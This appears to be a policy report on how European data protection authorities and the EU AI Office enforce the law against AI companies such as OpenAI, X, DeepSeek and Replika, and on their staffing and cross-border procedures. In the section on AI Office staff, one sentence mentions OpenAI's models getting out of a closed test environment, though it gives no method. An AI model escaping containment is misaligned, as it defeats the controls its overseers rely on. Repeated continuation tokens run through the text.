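Complaints about OpenAI now go to the Data Protection Commission. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) shows that it settled and closed a complaint from the Netherlands in May 2025. noyb filed another complaint for a user in Norway after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. noyb wants OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model. That complaint was still pending after 20 months.

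### Grok

In July 2024 users of the social network X noticed a setting, switched on by default, that let the company use their posts to train its chatbot Grok. The DPC, X's lead authority, applied to the Irish High Court on 6 August to stop this. Two days later X agreed to suspend its use of public posts collected from European users between 7 May and 1 August. It made this commitment permanent in September, which ended the court case. No lead authority had used such powers over AI before, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

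The undertaking covered less than three months of posts. Outsiders can't check whether X has kept to it, because Grok's answers wouldn't reliably show which posts it was trained on. In April 2025 the DPC opened a broader inquiry into whether X could lawfully train Grok on Europeans' public posts.

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, and posted them on X. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and within days X announced restrictions on such images. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry on 17 February. Neither of its Grok inquiries appears to have led to a decision by late 2026.

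### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of app store rankings in late January 2025. According to its privacy policy, the company kept users' data on servers in China. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what data it collected, on what legal basis, and where it stored the data. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

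By then the app had disappeared from Italian app stores. The order was still in force in March 2026, and the Cross-Border Data Forum describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. But DeepSeek publishes its models, so anyone can still download them or use them through another company. People who do so may not be sending any data to China, so the order still addresses the main privacy problem.

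In May 2025, Berlin's data protection authority asked DeepSeek to stop sending German users' data to China or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, and in June the authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, leaving the two companies to decide whether to remove it. According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, about a dozen European authorities were investigating DeepSeek in parallel in 2026. None appears to have published a final decision.

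### The cases side by side

The table uses France for Clearview and counts from the event or complaint that led to each case.

| Case | Trigger and main evidence | First binding measure | Final decision | Change in the product | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview (France) | Complaints; the company's advertising and replies to individuals | 18 months | 29 months, €20 million | None known | UK case still open after two rulings |
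| Replika (Italy) | Press reports; officials' tests | Probably weeks | About 26 months, €5 million | Age check, still deficient in 2025 | No known ruling |
| ChatGPT (Italy) | Press reports; privacy policy and company documents | 10 days | 19 months, €15 million | Notices, objection form, age checks | Fine annulled in 2026 |
| Grok, training (Ireland) | Default setting visible to users | About 2 weeks, by undertaking to the court | None known | X stopped using some posts | Case ended by agreement |
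| Grok, images (Ireland) | Press reports; images posted publicly | None known | None known | Restrictions before the inquiry began | None known |
| DeepSeek (Italy) | Sudden popularity, privacy policy; the company's reply | 2 days after the first request | None known | App left Italian stores | No known ruling |

### Urgent orders and fines

Article 58 of the GDPR lets an authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data, temporarily or permanently. The Garante could use this power directly against Luka, OpenAI and DeepSeek because none of them had a recognised EU establishment at the time. If a company has a lead authority elsewhere, Article 66 still lets any other authority concerned take urgent measures in its own country for up to three months. ADVANT Nctm points out that the Court of Rome's judgment leaves this exception intact. In Ireland, the DPC has to ask the High Court for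 an urgent suspension, as it did over Grok.

Urgent measures changed products much faster than fines. OpenAI made most of the required changes within a month of the Garante's order, and X yielded two days after the DPC went to court. The Garante fined OpenAI 18 months after those changes, and the fine was never paid. It fined Luka nearly two years after Replika returned to the Italian market.

This comparison understates the effect of fines a little. By the time the Garante fined OpenAI, the company had already corrected much of what the fine was for, so the fine had little left to change. The prospect of a fine may also be one reason companies obey urgent orders. But losing access to a market gives a company a more immediate reason to change its product than a fine does, because a company facing a fine has reason to hire lawyers and wait.

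The threat of losing a market works only if the company wants to stay in it. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and negotiated. DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it, and its app left the Italian app stores without any known change to how it handles data. Clearview had no European customers to lose, so the French order gave it no reason to comply. The AI Office can apply similar pressure, since the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model and can fine one that refuses. The largest developers sell in Europe, so they are more likely to respond like OpenAI than like Clearview.

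Fast changes also tend to be shallow. With only a few weeks to act, an authority can ask for a notice, a form or a question about the user's age, and check that it appears on the screen. OpenAI's first age check stopped only children who gave their real age. The Garante found that Replika's new age check was inadequate by going back and testing it.

Regulators can sometimes get deeper changes without an order. In June 2024 the DPC persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object and filters on the model's output, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The talks took nearly a year, but the DPC could influence the plan before Meta trained a model on the data.

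### What authorities could see

Almost everything that led to a binding measure was visible from outside the company. Officials could read the privacy notices, try the sign-up pages and see which settings were on by default. Journalists and users supplied much of the other evidence.

The Garante's latest known AI fine follows the same pattern. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000 after an investigation it opened on its own initiative. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, it found gaps in the privacy notice, weak age checks and inadequate protection of minors, and it found that the company had assessed risks and appointed an EU representative late. The GDPR requires a representative only from companies with no establishment in the EU, so the Court of Rome's reasoning did not prevent Italy from acting alone.

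The finding that OpenAI had no proven legal basis for training is a partial exception, since it concerned something users couldn't see. But the Garante relied on dates in the company's paperwork and didn't need to examine the training data. Most questions that would require a closer look at a model are still open, including how Luka trained Replika, whether X could lawfully train Grok on people's posts, and what OpenAI must do when ChatGPT falsely says someone committed a crime.

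This may be partly a matter of time, since harder questions take longer. Canada's experience suggests that an authority can answer some of them. Four Canadian regulators began investigating OpenAI in 2023, and in May 2026 they published a 128-page report concluding that the company had broken privacy laws in developing and deploying ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026) lists data collection, consent, accuracy and retention among the issues covered. The investigation took about three years, and by the time it ended OpenAI had replaced the models it offered in 2023.

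European data protection authorities have completed very few cases on how a developer built or tested a model, so the AI Office has little precedent on those questions.

### Did the authorities overreach?

Critics attacked the ChatGPT order as soon as it appeared. *ChatGPT interdit en Italie* (Wery, 2023) called it rushed and thinly reasoned, and said it missed the main questions AI raises under the GDPR. In a message that Benedetto (2023) quotes on an Italian mailing list, Carlo Blengino objected that the Garante's president had signed the order alone without explaining why it was so urgent. The full board ratified it on 8 April (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023).

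The complaint about missed questions has held up fairly well. After 19 months, the Garante's final decision still didn't settle whether training on public personal data is lawful or how accurate a chatbot has to be. The EDPB issued general guidance on training in December 2024, but it doesn't determine whether a particular company broke the law.

Critics can also point to inconsistency. In 2023 people could use ChatGPT in France but not in Italy, under the same law. Italy fined Clearview €20 million, while Austria did not fine it. Italy banned DeepSeek from processing its residents' data within days, while Berlin's authority asked Apple and Google to deal with the app. The authorities were often responding to the same product in the same form, although some variation is unavoidable when independent authorities have different cases and evidence.

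Whether the authorities stretched the law depends on the charge. A privacy notice that doesn't tell people how a company uses their data is an ordinary GDPR violation, whether or not the product is a chatbot. The Cross-Border Data Forum criticises the size of OpenAI's fine but considers the underlying findings difficult to contest. The charge over age checks is more debatable. OpenAI argued that neither the GDPR nor Italian law required them, and the Garante derived the duty from general provisions on appropriate safeguards. Its concern about unsuitable replies to children was as much about product safety as about data. The Court of Rome didn't rule on the age checks because it didn't need to.

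Defenders of the authorities reply that the authorities had no better law to use. In April 2023 the AI Act was still a proposal, and Parliament and the Council were divided over whether to treat chatbots as high-risk. Il Foglio (2023) argued that the ChatGPT order had reminded the public that Europe already had rules for AI. If the authorities had waited for the Act to become enforceable, ChatGPT would have lacked the notices, objection form and age checks that OpenAI introduced in 2023.

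Regulators could also use consumer protection law against AI products. Italy's competition authority did so in June 2025, when it opened a case against DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that the chatbot's answers could be false. But data protection authorities had the power to stop a service within days, and no other European regulator used a comparable power against ChatGPT in 2023.

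The argument from necessity is also weakening as the AI Act takes effect. When the DPC opened its inquiry into Grok's sexualised images in February 2026, the Act had no specific ban on systems that make them. Such a ban has applied since 2 December, so a regulator facing the same problem now doesn't have to treat it mainly as a misuse of personal data.

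## Staff, money and technical skill of the regulators

Italy's Garante took ten days to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and 19 months to finish its investigation. A few officials can draft an urgent order after reading a privacy notice, but finding out how a company built its product can occupy a team for years. The number of such investigations an authority can run depends on the size of its staff, their knowledge and their other legal duties.

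Article 52 of the GDPR requires every member state to give its DPA the people, money and equipment it needs. Most DPAs say they do not have enough. In 2023, 20 DPAs told the EDPB that they had too little money, and 23 said they had too few staff. *GDPR in practice* (2024), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reports these figures and gives the fullest account of how the shortages affect enforcement.

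### Budgets and workload

Governments gave data protection authorities more resources when the GDPR arrived. In its first evaluation of the law, in 2020, the Commission found that the authorities' staff had grown by 42% and their budgets by 49% across the European Economic Area, but it still called the overall situation unsatisfactory. Almost all the authorities had grown further by the end of 2023.

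The workload grew too. One official told FRA that complaints to their authority had risen by 80% in two years and would probably pass 20,000 that year, a record. Even if that authority had hired 42% more people over those two years, each employee would have had about 27% more complaints to handle. FRA doesn't name the authority, and others may have been under less pressure. But officials at many DPAs described backlogs and long waits, and officials at two said they couldn't comply with the duty to deal with every complaint.

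New laws added tasks unrelated to complaints. DPAs now have to supervise the data in EU border systems, for example, and in some countries they have duties under the EU's law on online platforms. Yet finance ministries in four member states refused to raise the DPA's budget because, they said, its functions hadn't changed. Two DPAs waited about two years for an annual budget.

The shortage varies by country. Interviewees from six member states thought their DPA had enough staff for its mandatory work. Lithuania's justice ministry concluded in a 2021 audit that the country's DPA would need twice as many people. FRA found that newer authorities and those in smaller countries were generally worse off. This matters in cross-border cases, where a small DPA may have to check the work of a much larger one.

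### What authorities give up

The Commission asked FRA for the study ahead of its own 2024 report on the GDPR. Between June 2022 and June 2023, FRA's researchers held 70 interviews with staff of the DPAs in all 27 member states. At most authorities they spoke separately to the head, an official in charge of international cooperation, and one in charge of complaints, investigations or sanctions. The interviews were confidential, and FRA did not fact-check their answers.

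Relying on interviewees' own accounts is a weakness, because people who want a bigger budget have a reason to describe their shortages as severe. At least one of their complaints looks doubtful. They said that companies in many member states had no obligation to cooperate with an investigation, but Article 31 of the GDPR imposes one, and the Irish DPC is investigating whether TikTok broke it.

Speaking to several people at each authority partly made up for this. At two DPAs, legal officers said they couldn't start certain investigations for lack of resources, while their managers said resources were sufficient. Both may have been sincere, because managers can see that the authority is meeting its obligations, while investigators can see the cases that nobody opened.

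When staff are short, most authorities protect complaint handling and cut other work. Interviewees said the cuts affected public information campaigns, advice to companies and legislators, participation in the EDPB's working groups and, in several countries, own-initiative investigations. Two authorities investigated only in the capital because they couldn't afford to travel elsewhere.

The law, more than officials' preferences, explains why DPAs put complaints first. A complainant who hears nothing for three months can take the DPA to court, but nobody can sue over an own-initiative investigation the DPA never began. One interviewee described complaints as a high-priority task and said their authority did "secondary tasks" with whatever resources remained. Extra staff will therefore tend to go to complaints first, unless the authority reserves some for other work.

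This is the wrong order of priorities for detecting gaps between documented and actual practice, because own-initiative investigations are a regulator's main way to look for hidden practices without a tip.

The AI Office is less exposed to this problem. The AI Act doesn't let complainants sue it for not responding, so it can set aside a trivial complaint and spend the time on a developer's safety records. It could also neglect a serious complaint, but this freedom probably helps it find hidden breaches.

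### Technical staff

In almost ten member states, interviewees told FRA that their DPA had too few information technology specialists. One DPA had two such specialists. These figures date from 2022 and 2023, before most DPAs had to deal with generative AI, and some have probably hired more specialists since.

Recruitment rules and low pay repeatedly came up as obstacles to hiring and keeping staff. Many DPAs have to recruit through general civil service competitions, which attract generalists who then need training. Pay is low, and in some countries national rules prevent the DPA from offering more. In at least eight DPAs, interviewees said that technology specialists would leave for the private sector once the authority had trained them. One official said that their authority had increased its staff by 30% in two years, but that some of the newcomers had left within a year and only two colleagues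 had been there for more than six years.

Equipment is also in short supply. Some interviewees said their DPA couldn't buy the portable devices investigators use to copy and examine data during an inspection. Without these devices, officials depend more on what the company chooses to export.

Some authorities hire outside help for skills they lack. Malta's DPA uses contractors for cases that need intensive forensic analysis, and Ireland's has a standing contract with a company that fills gaps in its technical expertise. Interviewees from seven DPAs found outsourcing useful, though some warned that it depends on continued funding. An outside specialist can recover deleted files or read code, but the authority still needs someone who knows what to ask for and can judge the results.

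### What the EDPB adds

The EDPB's own secretariat is small, with 47 staff in 2025, including some who work for the European Data Protection Supervisor and provide administrative support. The Board's budget that year was €8.823 million. The secretariat led the drafting of 21 opinions, organised more than 500 meetings and worked with outside lawyers on 15 EU court cases to which the Board was a party. The secretariat's head, Isabelle Vereecken, says in the EDPB's annual report that she would advise her 2018 self to "start bigger" when asking for staff. She secured an increase for 2026.

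The secretariat doesn't investigate companies. The Board helps with technical work most directly through its Support Pool of Experts, commissioning outside specialists to write reports, build tools and prepare training. In 2025 it published the results of seven projects and launched nine more.

| Project published in 2025 | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Methods for testing AI systems for bias and applying people's data rights to them | Authorities |
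| New version of the website auditing tool, with a video tutorial | Authorities, companies and the public |
| Managing privacy risks in large language models | Mainly developers and companies that use the models |
| Two training courses on AI and data protection | Companies' data protection officers, security staff and developers |
| Offline payments with a digital euro | Mainly legislators |

The auditing tool best shows what a shared pool can do. A small DPA with two technology specialists could hardly write such software, but once one authority has it, all can use it at no extra cost. Much of the rest of the 2025 output teaches companies how to comply, which is useful but doesn't add investigators to any authority.

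Publication can also be slow. In March 2024 Kris Shrishak finished his work on bias and data rights in AI, and the Board published it ten months later. The two courses took about six months to be published. The Board acknowledges that AI changes very fast and has started turning the courses into online versions that outsiders can propose changes to.

None of these projects put an expert on a particular case. The pool spreads knowledge well, but an authority still needs its own staff or a contractor to find out what one company's servers are doing.

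### Who supervises AI developers

Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). An older European Commission page lists more than 125. Only about half of the staff work in the units that supervise developers, because the Office also promotes AI research and innovation.

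Two units do most of the supervising, one for regulation and compliance and one for the safety of the most advanced models. Together they had 71 people at the start of August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Counts of the safety unit's staff differ slightly. Stan put the number at 36 in late July, while Virkkunen had told Parliament it was more than 40. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times figure of about 40 from September.

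Virkkunen says most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That puts the unit well ahead of a typical DPA. Cybersecurity specialists are well suited to explaining how OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment, but less clearly suited to judging whether a developer's tests for dangerous abilities were any good. The New York Times reported that the Office was still building the necessary know-how.

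The Commission has advertised contract posts in both units and expects about 40 more positions across them in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan for 53 extra staff, who would centralise enforcement and help run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out AI systems. The 53 may overlap with the 40. Some of the new staff will handle new duties, so they won't all add to the Office's capacity to investigate model developers.

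Outside estimates of what the Office needs are higher. Axel Voss, a German MEP, called for at least 200 people in the two units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An opinion piece in European Business Review points out that Virkkunen had promised 200 staff for the Commission's team on online platforms. None of these numbers comes with a public calculation of how much work each person could do, so they are best read as negotiating positions on the budget.

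National authorities are further behind. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would act as the single contact point for their market surveillance authorities. By March 2026 only eight had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The delay is probably smaller than this count suggests, because a government may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission. The count also doesn't measure staffing, since a country can notify a contact point that has only one official.

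Postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 gives governments time to catch up. But the ban on prohibited practices and the duty to disclose chatbots already apply, and their enforcement depends on these national bodies in the part of the market that the AI Office does not supervise.

### How many investigations the AI Office could run

The Commission sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies whose disclosures had fallen short. The Office also supervises providers that had disclosed enough, so 30 is a low estimate of the total. With 71 staff, it has at most about 2.4 people per provider.

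The number of people per model gives a similar impression. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found 39 published training summaries in August and judged that 20 more models should have had one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). That makes 59 models, or 1.2 people for each.

A full investigation needs far more than one or two people. Suppose that a third of the staff are busy with management, guidance and other work, and that the rest do nothing but investigate. Suppose also that each case takes a team of six, including lawyers and engineers, for 18 months, which comes to nine person-years. The number of cases completed in a year is then

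staff × 2/3 ÷ 9.

| Staff | Cases at once | Cases completed a year |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (safety unit, July 2026) | 4 | 2.7 |
| 71 (both units, August 2026) | 8 | 5.3 |
| 111 (both units with the 2027 posts) | 12 | 8.2 |
| 200 (Voss's minimum for both units) | 22 | 14.8 |

If about ten companies offer models with systemic risk, the safety unit would need just under four years to investigate each of them once. Developers replace their models several times in that period.

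The team size and duration are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. A team of three would double the output. But 18 months is not a pessimistic guess, since the DPC's TikTok investigation took more than three and a half years. At that pace, the safety unit would finish about one case a year. METR spent eleven weeks on a single question at Anthropic, even though the company consented and METR didn't have to write a decision that could withstand a court challenge. The calculation also leaves out the work of defending decisions, which DPA staff told FRA was expensive.

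The workload is growing too. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the computing threshold for systemic risk within months. The threshold reflects the technology of 2023, and the Commission could raise it, as experts and some governments have urged. The safety unit would then have fewer models to watch, which would improve the ratio of staff to models as much as a round of hiring would, and much sooner. But models just below the new threshold would escape the extra duties.

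Sweeps take much less staff time than investigations. If an official needs ten working days to study one company's answers to a request for information, 30 companies take 300 days, or about 1.4 person-years. That is less than a sixth of the time needed for one full investigation. An office of this size can review written answers from all its providers every year and fully investigate a handful of them. Companies can work out that few of them will be investigated, so how the Office chooses them matters a great deal. A developer that expects the Office to follow up inconsistencies in its answers has more reason to answer carefully than one that expects to be investigated when its turn comes in four years.

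### Is money the main constraint?

Officials at most data protection authorities (DPAs) think they need more staff and money. For the smallest authorities they are probably right, because two technology specialists can't inspect a whole country's companies, however the authority is organised, and an authority that can't pay for train travel will find little outside the capital.

The case is weaker elsewhere. The best test would compare authorities with similar budgets and different results, but they differ so much in the complaints they receive, their procedures and the size of the companies they supervise that the comparison is hard to interpret. Comparing different methods under the same budget, or different people doing the same task, avoids most of this difficulty.

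Denmark's DPA mapped its internal procedures and removed unnecessary steps. Its cases took two to four years in 2015 and less than one year by 2022. FRA didn't check the DPA's account, and extra staff may explain part of the improvement. Still, an authority that cuts its processing time by at least half while the GDPR is adding to its workload must have been wasting a lot of effort before. The DPA used much of the time it saved for advice and public awareness, so greater efficiency doesn't automatically lead to more investigations.

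The ICO got hundreds of websites to make corrections by sending letters, while its investigation of a single betting company took nearly two years. New York's department missed most of the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff found at the same companies. If the department had spent a larger budget in the same way, it would have carried out more checks that were just as weak.

Some obstacles would cost very little to remove. FRA recommends that DPAs be able to gather information under a concealed identity, with safeguards, and to widen an investigation when they discover further violations. Concealed identities would be especially useful for investigating AI products, because an official who registers under the authority's name may get more careful treatment than an ordinary customer. If it could widen an investigation, a regulator in the DPC's position might not need to open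 a separate case when a company corrects its earlier statements, provided the correction comes early enough.

If civil service rules set software salaries too low to attract good engineers, a DPA with a larger budget can only hire more people at the same pay. The AI Office competes for staff with the companies it supervises and with other governments. Transformer reported in 2025 that at least two AI Office staff had moved that year to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but cannot issue fines. The institute started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million.

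Political priorities may matter as much as staff, money or technical skill. According to Uuk, Voss wants a larger AI Office but also says that the Commission's working methods don't suit such a fast-changing technology. The New York Times reported in September that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had yet to decide whether to step up AI regulation, given the economic and geopolitical risks. More staff would not settle that question, and officials who don't know whether their superiors want a confrontation with OpenAI or Google will tend to request more information instead of taking enforcement action.

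The AI Office is probably limited less by its number of posts than by the time it takes to fill them with people who can read a developer's test logs. A few such people, free to choose their cases, would find more than a large unit that mostly reads companies' descriptions of themselves. But even a very good team of six can't be inside two companies at once, so the number of staff still limits how many investigations the office can run.

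## Cases that cross borders

A larger staff helps an authority finish its own investigation. But if a company under investigation operates across the EU, the one-stop-shop procedure requires the authority to share the case with its counterparts in other countries, and they can change the outcome.

### The one-stop-shop step by step

1. The authority that receives a complaint, or wants to open a case itself, works out who should lead. The lead authority is the one in the country of the company's main establishment, usually its EU head office. If another EU office takes the decisions about personal data, that office counts instead.
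2. The lead authority investigates and shares what it finds with the authorities concerned. These are the authorities of countries where the company has an office, where its conduct substantially affects people, or where someone has complained.
3. The lead authority sends them a draft decision. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", and if nobody does, the draft binds them all.
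4. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to object again. If it rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB.
5. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority, normally within one month, or two if the matter is complex. If it misses that deadline, a simple majority is enough.
6. The lead authority has one month to adopt a final decision that follows the Board's. The company can then go to court.

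If the authorities reject a complaint, the one that received it issues the rejection, so the complainant can challenge it in a local court.

A company with no EU office has no lead authority, so any national authority can act alone against it, as Italy's did against OpenAI in 2023. Opening an office gives the company a single regulator and, in practice, some choice over which one.

### How many cases there are, and how long they take

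The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* gives the latest counts.

| Cross-border activity in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Procedures to identify the lead and concerned authorities | 1,173 |
| New cases in the cross-border register | 414 |
| One-stop-shop procedures started | 1,299 |
| Final decisions | 572 |
| Formal requests for help between authorities | 376 |
| Informal requests for help | 4,200 |
| Binding decisions by the Board | 0 |

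These figures can't be combined into a success rate, because many of the decisions concern cases from earlier years. The count of final decisions also doesn't separate a large fine from a settled request for someone's data.

The Board attributes the lack of binding decisions to better cooperation. That is plausible, since it had to settle five disputes in 2022. But lead authorities may also have learned to anticipate objections, or may be finishing fewer contentious cases, and we can't tell which from the number of decisions.

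The Board's report gives no average duration, so the best evidence comes from individual cases. The DPC led all three in this table.

| Investigation | Opening to draft decision | Draft to final decision | Board involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy information | 24 months | 8 to 9 months | Yes |
| Meta's transfers to the United States | 22 months | 10 months | Yes |
| TikTok's transfers to China | 41 months | 2 months | No |

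A dispute between authorities seems to add six to eight months to a case. This is a substantial delay, but in all three cases the DPC spent much longer on its own investigation. Three cases against very large companies are weak evidence about the hundreds of smaller cases.

### Meta's transfers to the United States

The investigation of Meta's transfers took less than three years from its formal opening, but the complaint behind it dated from 25 June 2013. Max Schrems, an Austrian who later founded noyb, complained that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The Irish regulator declined to investigate because it considered itself bound by Safe Harbour, a Commission decision that allowed transfers to American companies that had signed up to certain privacy principles.

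Schrems went to court, and in October 2015 the Court of Justice struck Safe Harbour down. He resubmitted his complaint that December. By then Facebook was relying on standard contractual clauses, contract terms that the Commission has approved for sending data abroad. The regulator wrote a first draft decision in May 2016 but doubted that the clauses were valid. A week later it took that question to the Irish High Court, which referred it to the Court of Justice.

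On 16 July 2020, the EU Court of Justice ruled that standard contractual clauses were valid, but that authorities had to stop transfers under them if the data would not have essentially the same protection as in the EU. Ireland's Data Protection Commission sent Facebook a preliminary draft of a new decision on 28 August. Facebook challenged the draft in the Irish High Court, which halted the inquiry until 20 May 2021.

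The Data Protection Commission's (DPC) final decision, *In the matter of Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2023), describes the work that followed. The company, by now called Meta, answered the preliminary draft with 22 annexes, including several expert reports. It switched to a new version of the contractual clauses in August 2021, so the DPC had to assess both versions. Schrems and the United States government also made submissions. The DPC circulated its draft decision to the other authorities on 6 July 2022.

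| Stage | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, first court case and first draft | June 2013 to May 2016 | 35 |
| Second case in the Irish and EU courts | May 2016 to July 2020 | 50 |
| New inquiry, mostly halted by the High Court | July 2020 to May 2021 | 10 |
| Investigation up to the draft decision | May 2021 to July 2022 | 14 |
| Objections and the dispute before the Board | July 2022 to April 2023 | 9 |
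| Final decision | April to May 2023 | 1 |

The case took just under ten years. The second court case and the High Court's halt accounted for about half of that, even without counting the dispute over Safe Harbour. The exchange between the authorities, which critics of the one-stop-shop often blame for delays, took less than a tenth of the time.

The ten years went on working out what the law required, not on discovering what Meta was doing. Meta never hid that it sent data to the United States, and the DPC worked from facts that Meta had supplied or that nobody appeared to dispute. If a company hid a practice, the regulator would have to find it first, and could then face all the same legal arguments.

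### What the other authorities changed

All 47 other authorities agreed that Meta had broken the law and should suspend the transfers. The authorities of Austria, France, Spain and Hamburg, which acted for all the German authorities, objected that this wasn't enough. According to the Data Protection Commission (2023), all four wanted a fine, and two also wanted Meta to deal with the data it had already sent.

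The DPC refused, arguing that anything beyond the suspension would exceed what was "appropriate, proportionate and necessary". On 13 April 2023, the EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2023* (2023) ruled against the DPC on both points. The DPC's final decision of 12 May fined Meta €1.2 billion, ordered it to suspend future transfers within five months, and gave it six months to stop unlawfully processing and storing the earlier data in the United States.

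Four of the 47 authorities turned a draft decision with no fine into a €1.2 billion penalty. They needed the Board's support, but any one of them could have made the Board consider the question.

The authorities had spent years establishing that Meta's transfers of data to the United States were unlawful. Meta's deadlines were 12 October and 12 November 2023 (Matheson, *EU-US Data Transfers Back in the Spotlight Following Record €1.2bn Fine*). But within two months, on 10 July, the Commission adopted a new decision allowing transfers to the United States, which gave Meta another legal route before either deadline. The General Court later upheld that decision (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*).

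### Criticism of the Irish authority

In May 2021 the European Parliament called on the Commission to take legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly. It also regretted that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had gone to court in 2016 instead of deciding Max Schrems's complaint. Other critics say the DPC investigates too narrowly and punishes too lightly.

The outcomes partly support the charge of leniency. The Board's intervention more than quadrupled WhatsApp's fine and added the fine in the Meta case. In December 2022 the Board also overruled the DPC in three cases about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The DPC had been willing to accept that the companies' contracts with users allowed them to use data without asking for consent, for purposes that included personalised advertising. The Board told it to find violations instead.

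The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) has a good defence for going to court in 2016. The Court of Justice had ruled the year before that only it could declare a European Commission decision invalid, so a regulator that doubted one had to go through the courts. But the Court's 2020 judgment partly supported the DPC's critics, because it left the standard contractual clauses in place and pointed to regulators' own power to stop data transfers. With hindsight, the DPC could probably have used that power in 2016.

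The DPC can answer the charge of leniency by pointing out that 43 of the 47 authorities raised no objection to its draft decision on Meta. Some of them may have lacked the staff to study it, so their silence is weak evidence of agreement. No EU court has yet ruled on whether the Board's higher penalties were justified, so it isn't settled whether the DPC was too lenient in law.

The criticism that enforcement is slow fits the TikTok case better than the Meta case. The DPC took 41 months to produce its TikTok draft, and no court order explains the delay. TikTok's correction about its servers doesn't explain it either, because the correction came after the draft.

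### Whether the Board can order an investigation

The three cases from December 2022 also led to a dispute over how far the Board can direct a lead authority. They began in 2018, when noyb filed complaints on behalf of people in Belgium, Germany and Austria. Some authorities objected that the DPC had never examined whether the companies were using sensitive data, such as information about people's health, religion or political opinions. The Board agreed and told the DPC to carry out new investigations and write new draft decisions.

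A dispute over the scope of a case matters more for detection than one over the size of a fine. If a lead authority defines a case narrowly, it may never examine the practice that worries the complainants, and the other authorities can't see inside the company themselves.

The DPC accepted most of what the Board had decided but asked the General Court to annul the orders to investigate, and lost on 29 January 2025. The judgment, *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025), describes the Board's instructions, and McCann FitzGerald's *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System* summarises the reasoning. The court held that an objection can concern any alleged violation, and that nothing in the GDPR excludes an objection that the lead authority has failed to analyse something. It also held that the one-stop-shop's aim of simplifying procedure can't take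 priority over protecting people's data, and it rejected the argument that orders to investigate threaten an authority's independence.

The Board can use this power only if it identifies a clear "shortcoming" in the lead authority's analysis, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC's challenge to EDPB powers dismissed*.

McCann FitzGerald finds part of the reasoning hard to reconcile with EU law, under which an EU body needs a clear grant of power. The Board isn't necessarily authorised to order investigations just because the law doesn't forbid it. The objection is reasonable, but if the Board couldn't order investigations, a lead authority could keep any question out of a case by not asking it. The Board lists the three cases as closed and mentions no appeal by the DPC.

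The judgment left one gap. Under its own guidelines, the Board can order a wider investigation when a case began with a complaint, but not when the lead authority opened the case on its own initiative. As McCann FitzGerald notes, this gives a lead authority that wants to keep control of the scope a reason to open the case itself. The Meta and TikTok transfer cases were both own-initiative cases.

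### Whether companies can challenge the Board

In February 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union let WhatsApp challenge the European Data Protection Board directly because the Board's position was final and Ireland's Data Protection Commission could not change the result.

At the end of 2025, seven other company challenges to binding decisions were pending, six by Meta's companies and one by TikTok. The oldest dates from 2022, and one concerns the €1.2 billion decision on transfers.

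Companies have a right to have a court review a decision that can cost them more than a billion euros. But a company's case against the Board in the EU court in Luxembourg may raise many of the same issues as its case against the lead authority in a national court, and the national court may prefer to wait for the EU court's ruling.

If the Board wasn't involved, the decision can be challenged only in the national courts. In the TikTok case, they ruled on the fine fairly quickly. According to The Next Web, the Irish High Court upheld it in June 2026, about 14 months after the DPC's decision.

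### The new procedural rules

The EU has tried to speed up cross-border cases with Regulation 2025/2518, *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (European Parliament and Council, 2025). The Parliament and Council adopted it on 26 November 2025 and published it on 12 December (Pingen, 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*), and it applies from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox, 2025). Its rules on investigations cover only complaints lodged and own-initiative cases opened after that date, so they won't speed up the DPC's current inquiries into Grok.

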